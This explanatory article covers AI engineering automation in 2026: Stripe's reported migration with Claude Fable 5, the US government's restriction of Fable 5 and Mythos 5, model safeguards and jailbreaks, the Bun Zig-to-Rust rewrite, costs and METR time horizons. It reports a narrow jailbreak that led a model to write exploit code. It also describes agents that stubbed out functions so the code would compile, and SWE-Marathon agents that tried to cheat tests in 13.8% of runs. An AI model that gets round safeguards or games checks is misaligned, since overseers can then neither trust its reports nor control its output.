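# AI models that do months of engineering work in days, and why governments treat them as a security matter

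## What is engineering automation by AI, and why is it a security question?

Engineering automation by AI is the use of AI models to do technical work, mostly writing and changing software, that engineers would otherwise do by hand. Two events in one week of June 2026 linked it to national security. On 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and reported that the payments firm Stripe had used it to finish a software migration in a day, when a team would have needed over two months. On 12 June the US government restricted Fable 5 and a companion model, Claude Mythos 5, on national-security grounds, and Anthropic took both offline.

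The reported reason for the government's order was a cybersecurity concern, not the speed of Stripe's migration. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safety controls, and the demonstration that the company reviewed consisted of finding minor flaws in software.

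So anyone who connects broad engineering skill with the security response has to show the connection, and there is a decent argument for it. Stripe's code ran to 50 million lines, and a model that can navigate that much of somebody else's software has a good part of what it needs to find the weak points in it. Even an impressive migration doesn't show how large that part is, so it has to be tested separately.

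### Models, agents and tokens

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to write, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. The category has no fixed threshold, so a model can drop out of it without changing when more capable models appear. The model that migrated Stripe's code also reads charts, analyses trades and answers biology questions, so a government that restricts it because of one ability also restricts the others.

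On its own, a model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again without a person at each step. An agent asked to repair a program that crashes, for example, opens the files, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries something else, perhaps two hundred times. Much of the work that models now do in place of engineers follows this pattern, and the runs have become long. *Claude Fable 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, describes engineering jobs that last for days, with one lead agent directing hundreds of others or even more than a thousand.

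Developers count and price this work in tokens, which are units of text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written, so an agent that read two million tokens of code and wrote 200,000 would have cost $30. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40, the same job costs $24. Long runs cost more than this calculation suggests because an agent rereads the same material many times, although rereading stored text is steeply discounted.

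Producing tokens takes inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. (Training, the stage in which the model learns from data, is a separate expense.) Using more inference compute often improves the model's work. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers let models use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, with particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. More inference compute can also make the work faster. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that produces tokens up to two and a half times as quickly, at double the price. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend, whether that user is a bank, a university or a criminal gang.

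### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, kept records of its use for 30 days to look for patterns of abuse, and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to monitor its exchanges with users. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

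The classifiers also blocked a good deal of harmless work, as Anthropic intended. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block requests that were probably innocent but had a small chance of being harmful, so that a user who got past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. As a result, they sometimes blocked ordinary programmers whose debugging questions looked like the start of an attack.

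A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks vary from narrow ones, which work only for a specific behaviour, to universal ones, which work for a wide range of harmful requests. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards for breaking Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for its own models and for everyone else's. Because jailbreaks vary so much, news that someone has jailbroken a model is not very informative without details of what the model then produced.

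### Dual use, uplift and diffusion

Something is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes. Finding flaws in software is an example. Suppose a shop's website shows each customer an invoice at an address ending in the invoice number, such as 1041. If the programmer forgot to make the site check who is asking, anyone who changes 1041 to 1042 sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. An engineer who notices this while reading the code can add the missing check in two lines, while a thief can write a short script to collect every invoice. Both do the same work to find the flaw, so a request to "read this code and tell me what is wrong with it" could come from either.

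A filter can hardly tell the engineer from the thief by the request alone. Blocking the question would also block the engineer, who asks it every day. A filter that allows the question has to catch the thief later, when the thief wants a working attack. The June dispute involved this problem, as Anthropic described the supposed jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

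Whether such an answer matters depends on uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a user beyond what other available tools already give. If beginners manage some harmful task 10% of the time with a search engine and older software, and 12% of the time with a new model, the uplift is two percentage points, however impressive the model's answers look. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the alternatives. A skilled model can provide little uplift, as the bypass behind the June order shows. The bypass led Fable 5 to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, but when Anthropic gave the same job to other models, every one it tested could do it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from that bypass. We can't infer from this result what a wider jailbreak would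 have released.

The comparison also shifts over time because of capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from its first developer to other firms, states and individuals. Falling prices and copying both contribute. In distillation, a developer copies a stronger model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, and Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this to Claude. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, and nobody can recall these models after release. Governments worry about both the uplift from any single model and the number of people who have the ability. Diffusion reduces the first, because users could get the same help elsewhere, and increases the second.

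### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June order, share the same underlying model and cost the same, but they differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with all the classifiers in place. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of security teams and operators of important infrastructure so that they could look for holes in their own systems before attackers did. It also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted.

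The security teams belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged too dangerous for general release. By late May, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, like the missing check on the invoices. Defenders have many of these flaws to fix, and an attacker with the same model might find many too.

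Only the safeguards separate the public Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5, so bypassing them could alarm officials in a way that bypassing a weak chatbot's safeguards would not. A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would give any subscriber something close to Mythos 5, but a narrow jailbreak would not. Much of the argument in June was about which kind the government had seen.

Newer models have since overtaken both. Anthropic released version 5.1 and then, on 9 November, version 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model offered, as before, in a guarded version for everyone and a less guarded one for organisations that apply. As of December 2026, the strongest models open to the public are Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Their ranking depends on the task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the general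 capability index of the research group Epoch AI. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering.

### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate the claims that a model does a task faster, that a firm with the model produces more, and that a hostile actor with the model becomes more dangerous. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

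The Stripe result falls under the claim about tasks. Judging it requires knowing how long the model took, how good the result was, and how long people would have needed. The last figure is always the least certain, because no team actually spent the two months doing the work.

Writing code faster need not increase a firm's output by the same amount, because somebody still has to decide what is worth building, check what the model has made and answer for it when it breaks. The work also has to be good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own working week. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its index. On the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, so it still fails on more than half. But Fable 5.1 scored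 only 17.9%, so an argument that rests on these failures could become outdated.

A fast migration is weak evidence for the claim about hostile actors. An attacker must first get access to the ability despite any safeguards, and it must exceed what they could have had anyway. Other parts of an attack, such as choosing a victim or moving the stolen money, may have little to do with code, and defenders are using similar models to fix vulnerabilities. Engineering and attacking skill do seem to rise together. Anthropic reports that between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the Fable score on a demanding coding test rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, and the Mythos score on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. But this compares only two versions on two tests, and neither test involved a real victim.

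The danger could also grow without any gain in productivity. A firm that moves its payment system to new code needs the result to work everywhere and keep working next year, while a thief who tries a thousand websites can tolerate a tool that fails on 990 of them. A model too unreliable to replace a single engineer might therefore still be very useful to the thief, and a government that waited for productivity figures before worrying about attackers would be using the wrong measure.

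## How can a model do months of engineering in days?

Most of the time saved comes from splitting a job into thousands of small pieces and having many copies of a model work on them at once, day and night, while ordinary software checks the results. The Stripe migration is the best-known example, but Anthropic described it in only two sentences, so the details of the method have to come from engineers who did similar jobs in 2026 and wrote about what happened, including what went wrong.

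### What Stripe reported

A migration moves working software to a new language, version or library without changing what the software does. Anthropic said Fable 5 did Stripe's migration in one day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The model worked across 50 million lines of Ruby, a programming language, but Anthropic did not say how many of those lines it changed, and it may have been a small fraction.

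Anthropic also didn't give the size of the team, the computing power used, the hours people spent reviewing the result or the defects found later. Without the team's size we can't work out how much labour the model replaced, because two months is six person-months for a team of three and twenty for a team of ten. Stripe's own statement is vaguer. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026), an anonymous blog post, quotes Stripe as saying the job "would've taken us more than two months by hand", with no mention of a whole team.

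The claim has also changed as others have repeated it. Stripe described months of engineering compressed into days. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* changed "months" to "five months", and other accounts have changed "days" to "hours". Anthropic's announcement supports neither change.

Stripe had already changed huge codebases in a day without a language model. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes how two engineers reformatted 25 million lines of Ruby on a Saturday in 2024. Its *Migrating millions of lines of code to TypeScript* describes how the company converted 3.7 million lines of JavaScript to a related language on a Sunday in 2022. In both cases, a conventional program applied fixed rules to every file, and the slow part was writing that program. The Ruby formatter was six years old by the time of the 2024 change,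 and two engineers had worked on it full time since 2022.

Fixed rules are enough for formatting because the right answer depends only on the text of the file. Other migrations need a decision at each spot. Suppose a function used to return nothing when a customer's record was missing, and the new version raises an error. The code that prints receipts should perhaps skip that customer, while the code that closes accounts should stop and alert somebody. An engineer or a model has to read the surrounding code to know which response is right. Stripe's *Minions* mentions that some teams at the company already used AI agents for migrations too tricky for a fixed program. The words "by hand" suggest that the Fable 5 job was of this sort. If so, the model did something that the Saturday method could not.

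In an earlier migration at Stripe, a team used Claude models to move 10,000 lines of code from the language Scala to Java in four days, against an estimate of ten engineering weeks, according to Anthropic's *Stripe deploys Claude Code to 1,370 engineers with zero-configuration enterprise rollout*. Ten weeks is 50 working days, so the work went about twelve times as fast if one engineer ran it, but only about four times as fast if three did. The Fable 5 figures imply a ratio of at least forty in calendar time. The two cases are weak evidence of a trend because the jobs were different, and Stripe was using six coding assistants at the time of the earlier migration and had not isolated the effect of any one of them.

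Other customers report similar numbers. Anthropic reports that the security firm Wiz moved a 50,000-line library from Python to Go in about a day of active development, a job estimated to take two to three months. These cases are decent evidence that such speeds happen, but they are poor evidence of how often, because Anthropic publishes them to sell its product and is unlikely to feature a customer whose migration failed.

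### Splitting the job and running the loop

The best record of the method is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't neutral. But it includes the costs and a list of mistakes, and outsiders have gone through the public record of the changes.

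The rewrite was meant to reduce memory errors. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when somebody forgot to release a piece of it or released it twice. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, rejects many of these mistakes.

According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner began by discussing the rewrite with Claude for about three hours, after which Claude wrote some 600 lines of rules for translating common Zig patterns into Rust. The rules were then tested on three of the 1,448 files. According to Anthropic's guide to such projects, one agent translated the files by the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third compared the results to find rules that were missing or wrong. The trial exposed two serious problems that would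 otherwise have spread through the codebase.

Next Sumner split the job by file and set the agents to work in parallel, all on one copy of the code. Within two minutes, one agent had set aside all the agents' unsaved changes and another had reset the folder to an earlier state. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands that had caused the problem and used four copies with 16 agents on each, or 64 at the peak. Stripe avoids the problem by giving each of the agents it uses for everyday work a separate cloud machine, which is ready in ten seconds and has no access to real customer data.

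For every file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that the new code gave a system library a piece of memory to close later but freed it immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed. The faulty code had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

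At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of it worked yet. Sumner had forbidden them to run the compiler because each run takes minutes and would have held everyone up. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history by kiriz, found that 73% of the saved changes arrived in under 30 seconds.

When the compiler finally ran, it produced about 16,000 errors. A script sorted them by module, each agent fixed a share, the reviewers checked the repairs and the compiler ran again. The agents had been told to get everything to compile, so they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The behaviour stopped a few hours later.

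The next step was testing. Bun had about 60,000 tests, small programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Each failure went back to an agent as a new task, along with its error message. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and a day and a half after that, all the tests passed on Linux. Windows took longer. Once the tests passed on every system, Sumner confirmed that they were really running and merged the new code into the main version.

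Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. When the same mistake kept appearing, Sumner corrected the rule and ran the affected files again instead of repairing each one by hand. By kiriz's count, 88 of the 6,778 saved changes came from Sumner's own computer.

The job took 11 days because the agents worked in parallel, with no nights or weekends off. If all 64 ran throughout, they worked for almost 17,000 hours in total. Sumner guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which is about 6,000 working hours, so the agents may well have used more hours than the engineers would have.

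Anthropic did not describe the set-up for Stripe's migration, but Stripe's everyday agents follow a shorter version of the same loop. The agent makes a change on its own machine, fixed software formats the code, and the tests run. If a test fails and no automatic repair exists, the agent gets one more try before an engineer takes over. Stripe adds more than 1,300 changes a week to its code this way. They contain no human-written lines, but a person reviews each one.

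### Why an automatic check matters so much

An agent makes many mistakes, so the loop works only if something catches them quickly and with little effort. Migrations are unusually well suited to this because the new program should handle any given input as the old one did. Nobody has to debate what the customer wanted.

Stripe is an unusually good place to try it. Stripe reports that it has about 1.2 million tests for its Ruby code, which would take four months to run one after another. They take a few minutes because Stripe spreads them over many machines and runs only the tests that a change could affect. Stripe's *Sorbet* describes another program, which checks the whole Ruby codebase for mismatched types of data, such as a date where there should be a price. An agent at Stripe can therefore learn almost immediately that it has broken something. A firm with the same model but hardly any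 tests shouldn't expect the same result.

When a project has no ready-made tests, a model can build them first. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript over a weekend, and the new version ran to 165,000 lines. He had no test suite for it, so Claude wrote a script that ran both versions through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. Claude then designed more tests and ran them for four nights in a row, fixing what broke. Anthropic advises anyone who builds a check like this to confirm that it passes the original program and fails a deliberately broken copy.

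Rebuilding old video games is a clearer example of the same thing. A game from 2001 was sold as machine code, the raw instructions for the console's processor, while its programmers' source code usually stayed with the studio. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code until it compiles to exactly the same machine code. The check is quick and objective. If a single byte differs, an AI agent doing this work looks at where and tries again.

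Chris Lewis used Claude to work on rebuilding *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game (Willison, 2025). Gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes a trial of a pipeline built around a language model, which matched 74% of 60 functions, the named blocks that make up a program, from two real projects. In Gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, the engineer behind that trial tried a whole Game Boy Advance game with unusually large functions and reached 51%. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild commercial games that would once have taken volunteer teams years.

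Even a perfect check covers only what it measures. Lewis wants the new code to look like something a programmer of the time might plausibly have written. Ugly code can also produce the right bytes, so somebody still has to read it.

Some jobs have no such check, like designing a new checkout page. Agents could produce a hundred designs overnight, but no program can reliably identify which one customers will trust. A person has to look at them, or the firm has to try them on real shoppers and wait, so the decision comes no faster. Much engineering mixes parts that software can check with parts that need human judgement, and the speed-up applies mainly to the parts software can check.

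The checks can also be worse than they look. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who leads the development of Zig, argues that the test suite in Sumner's project let many bugs through in the old code, and questions whether it is enough to check a million new lines that nobody has reviewed (Kelley, 2026).

I think Kelley is largely right about the tests.

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. In one, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the old code had used 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. No test project exceeded the new limit, but some users' projects did. In another, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust drops that kind of line from the finished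 product, so a necessary step ran in the version that developers use for testing but not in the one that users received.

Two agents reviewed every line, and Sumner read a good deal of the code side by side with the original, so "nobody has reviewed" is too strong. Rust's compiler also catches some of the memory errors that the old tests missed, although its guarantees are partly switched off in about 4% of the new code. People are using the Rust version, which Anthropic has shipped in its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June. Willison (2026) found signs of it in an ordinary installation. Nineteen known regressions, all since fixed, is a good record for a rewrite of this size, but there may be others that nobody has run into yet.

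### What more computing power buys

A reliable check lets a firm use extra computing power to make more attempts at a task. If each of five agents independently has a 30% chance of getting a hard repair right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and tests can show which repair works. Without tests, the firm would have no quick way to choose among the five. The gain is smaller in practice because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. On a larger scale, Krieger ran the entire migration three times, improving the rules and discarding the output after each of the first two runs, and kept only the third version.

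More computing power also lets a model reason longer before it acts. This helps most when a hasty edit would cause problems elsewhere in the code. Bun's modules depended on one another in circles, so the agents had to work out where each piece of code belonged before moving any of it. A better model needs less of this reasoning. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 beat the other frontier models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult coding tasks, even at a medium effort setting.

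The most visible way to do months of work in days is to run more agents at once. In an extreme case, Live Science reported in *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Adding agents helps only while there are separate pieces of work to give them. By Gergely's timeline, the agents wrote Bun's new code in about two days, and getting the tests to pass took about five. Doubling the number of agents writing code would have saved a day at best. The machine also limited testing, since some tests used up all its network connections or wrote gigabytes to its disk, and it crashed several times. Stripe stops its agents after one or two full rounds of tests because it expects each further round to achieve less. Researchers use time horizons to measure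 a separate limit, which is how long a single agent can work before it loses track of the task.

### What it costs

The quantities in this example are assumed and don't come from Stripe. Suppose a firm divides a migration into 2,000 batches, and an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 for each batch, for a total of 400 million read and 40 million written. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the reading costs $4,000 and the writing $2,000, or $6,000 in all. Five engineers working on the same job for two months, each at 167 hours a month and $100 an hour, would cost $167,000.

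On these numbers the model is almost 28 times cheaper. But the $6,000 pays for a single pass with no human review, and the comparison is sensitive to its assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost with the model |
|---|---|
| One pass, no human review | $6,000 |
| The whole job run three times | $18,000 |
| One pass, half an hour of human review per batch | $106,000 |
| One pass, an hour of human review per batch | $206,000 |
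| Each batch costs as much as a file in the Bun rewrite | $228,000 |

The cost comparison depends heavily on review time and hardly at all on repeating the job. At $100 an hour, the model stops being cheaper once people spend more than about 48 minutes reviewing each batch. The comparison is just as sensitive to the estimate for the engineers. If two of them could have done the work in two months, the cost by hand falls to $67,000, and even half an hour of review per batch makes the model more expensive. A serious fault in a payment system could cost more than any figure in the table.

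Sumner reports that Bun's agents used 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of stored text that they reread, for a total of about $165,000 at list prices. The Decoder gives the price of rereading as $1 per million tokens, which makes rereading the largest item at $72,000, despite the discount. Fresh input came to $59,000 and output to $34,500, and the three items together match Sumner's total. That is $114 per file, about $90 of it for reading, compared with $3 per batch in the illustration. For each file, the agents read about four million tokens of fresh text, 20 times the illustration's figure for a batch, and reread about 50 million tokens of stored text. The reviews, compiler errors and failed tests all used tokens.

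At $100 an hour, Sumner's three engineers would have cost about $600,000 for the year. The rewrite was about 33 times faster than the estimate but still cost more than a quarter of that amount, not counting Sumner's own time. The model is therefore much more useful to someone in a hurry than to someone who only wants to save money, at least until prices fall further.

Smaller jobs cost less but can still feel expensive. Pixelhop's *Our first real test of Fable 5* describes a reorganisation of existing code that would have cost about $476 at list prices. The firm was delighted with the quality but wondered whether it could afford to do it again.

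Sumner also doubts that anyone would have paid for the year of work, since it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. The realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep repairing the crashes. If he is right, Anthropic spent up to $165,000 worth of its own computing power on a rewrite it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving $600,000. Whether projects like this raise a firm's output depends on how valuable they are.

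## How long are the tasks that models can finish, and where is the trend heading?

The best models can now finish software tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from a November 2026 report by METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites them from The Information's coverage of the report. A week is much less than the two months of team time that Stripe reported saving on its migration. The figures are compatible because METR counts only work that has to be done as a whole, while most of a migration can be split into separate tasks.

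### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that METR predicts the model will complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. To measure task lengths, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. If three engineers finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours and a fourth gives up after six, the length is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, or 3 hours.

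An agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which starts near 100% success on very short tasks and falls towards zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

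Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that its chances fall faster as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

t = 2^((α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β)

Suppose that t is in hours and that some model has an α of 2.4 and a β of 0.6. At 50% the logarithm of q / (1 − q) is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of 2.4 / 0.6, which is 2⁴, or 16 hours. At 80% the logarithm is 1.386, and the horizon falls to about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives a prediction for every other length:

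| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 31% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 12% |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 2% |

The same model has a horizon of two working days or a single morning, depending on how often it has to succeed. At a 99% success rate, its horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

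Retrying a failed task helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where more attempts would have helped.

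The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, not, as people often assume, how long it can run unattended. METR's agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 16 hours. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 working on engineering jobs for days, but this is weak evidence about its horizon, because an agent can spend days on a long series of easy steps.

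The human times also need careful interpretation, because METR's contractors are as unfamiliar with each task as a new hire or freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker. A task that METR rates at 16 hours may take the engineer who wrote the system an afternoon.

### Why a thousand short jobs don't make a long one

METR counts work as a single task only if people couldn't easily split it into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

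By this rule, most of a migration is a collection of short tasks. Sumner's estimate for rewriting Bun by hand works out to about four hours per file. METR had already measured a 50% horizon of more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model much older than the one Sumner used, so the typical file was within reach of that older model. Some of the work, such as untangling the modules, was harder to split, but Sumner supervised it throughout, so even this part doesn't show what an agent can do alone.

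Stripe's result therefore suggests that a firm can get months of work out of a model with a shorter time horizon, if the work can be split into smaller tasks and somebody sets it up well. It is poor evidence that Fable 5 itself has a horizon of months.

### What METR has measured

METR's main set of tasks in 2026, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The estimates rise steeply from one generation of models to the next, and so does the uncertainty:

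| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals at the bottom of the table are wide because the set has few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, but only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. A true horizon of 20 hours would therefore be hard to distinguish from one of 50. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

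The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had no human times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it used estimates. Human times are hard to get for such tasks because paying several engineers to spend days on the same problem is expensive, and many of them would fail. If the estimates are twice the true times, the time horizons calculated for the best models will also be too long.

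In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR published its replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that reached about a work week on the new set. METR acknowledges that most of the human times in this set are estimates too, so the work-week figure deserves less confidence than the older readings of an hour or two.

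### Tests of longer projects

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Marathon* from 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, or one to ten weeks of full-time work. In one, an agent has to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, from the language Go into Rust. In others, it has to write a compiler or build a working copy of Slack, the office chat program. Most tasks come with some tests that the agent can use as it works, but the final grade depends on stricter hidden ones. The compiler, for example, has to produce programs that behave like those from gcc, a standard compiler, on 896 tests.

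Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Agents often checked their own work badly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early.

Agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of runs, for instance by looking for the reference solution or a way around the tests. The researchers found these attempts with the help of a language model, and not all of the attempts succeeded. Cheating is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave agents alone with a long job, because a passing test is only useful if the agent has done the work.

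The result fits METR's measurements reasonably well. On the illustrative curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 31% of 40-hour tasks and 6% of 400-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because METR had not published horizons for some of the main models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Desai and colleagues also gave the agents only two to ten hours per task, and some might have done better with more time.

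SWE-Marathon also helps explain why the Bun rewrite succeeded. One of its tasks is to translate a 70,000-line program from Java into Rust, a much smaller job than rewriting Bun. But an agent in SWE-Marathon gets its instructions once and nobody steps in when it goes wrong, whereas Sumner kept correcting Bun's agents. Agents supervised by an expert can apparently finish projects that they often fail on their own.

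The strongest models in SWE-Marathon were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 would very probably score higher. But the 30% ceiling shows that in mid-2026, around the time Anthropic announced Stripe's one-day migration, agents were still unreliable on projects of several weeks.

Two other tests add less evidence. Epoch AI's MirrorCode has 24 tasks in which an agent writes software from scratch to match an existing program. Desai and colleagues criticise it for relying on a single kind of check, and note that agents have tried to cheat on it too. Fable 5's lead on FrontierCode shows that it is better than its rivals at hard coding tasks, but doesn't show how long a task any of them can finish.

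### Work that no program can grade

Nearly all these tasks have an answer that software can check, and models are weaker on tasks without one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks in METR's November report. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

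METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends in them to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI has found a similar gap internally, where its models do worse on jobs from employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

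Naam is probably right that the chart overstates what models can do in ordinary work. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The size of the gap Naam describes is less certain, because Naam didn't have METR measurements of these models and relied on horizons that forecasters inferred from the models' scores on a general capability index.

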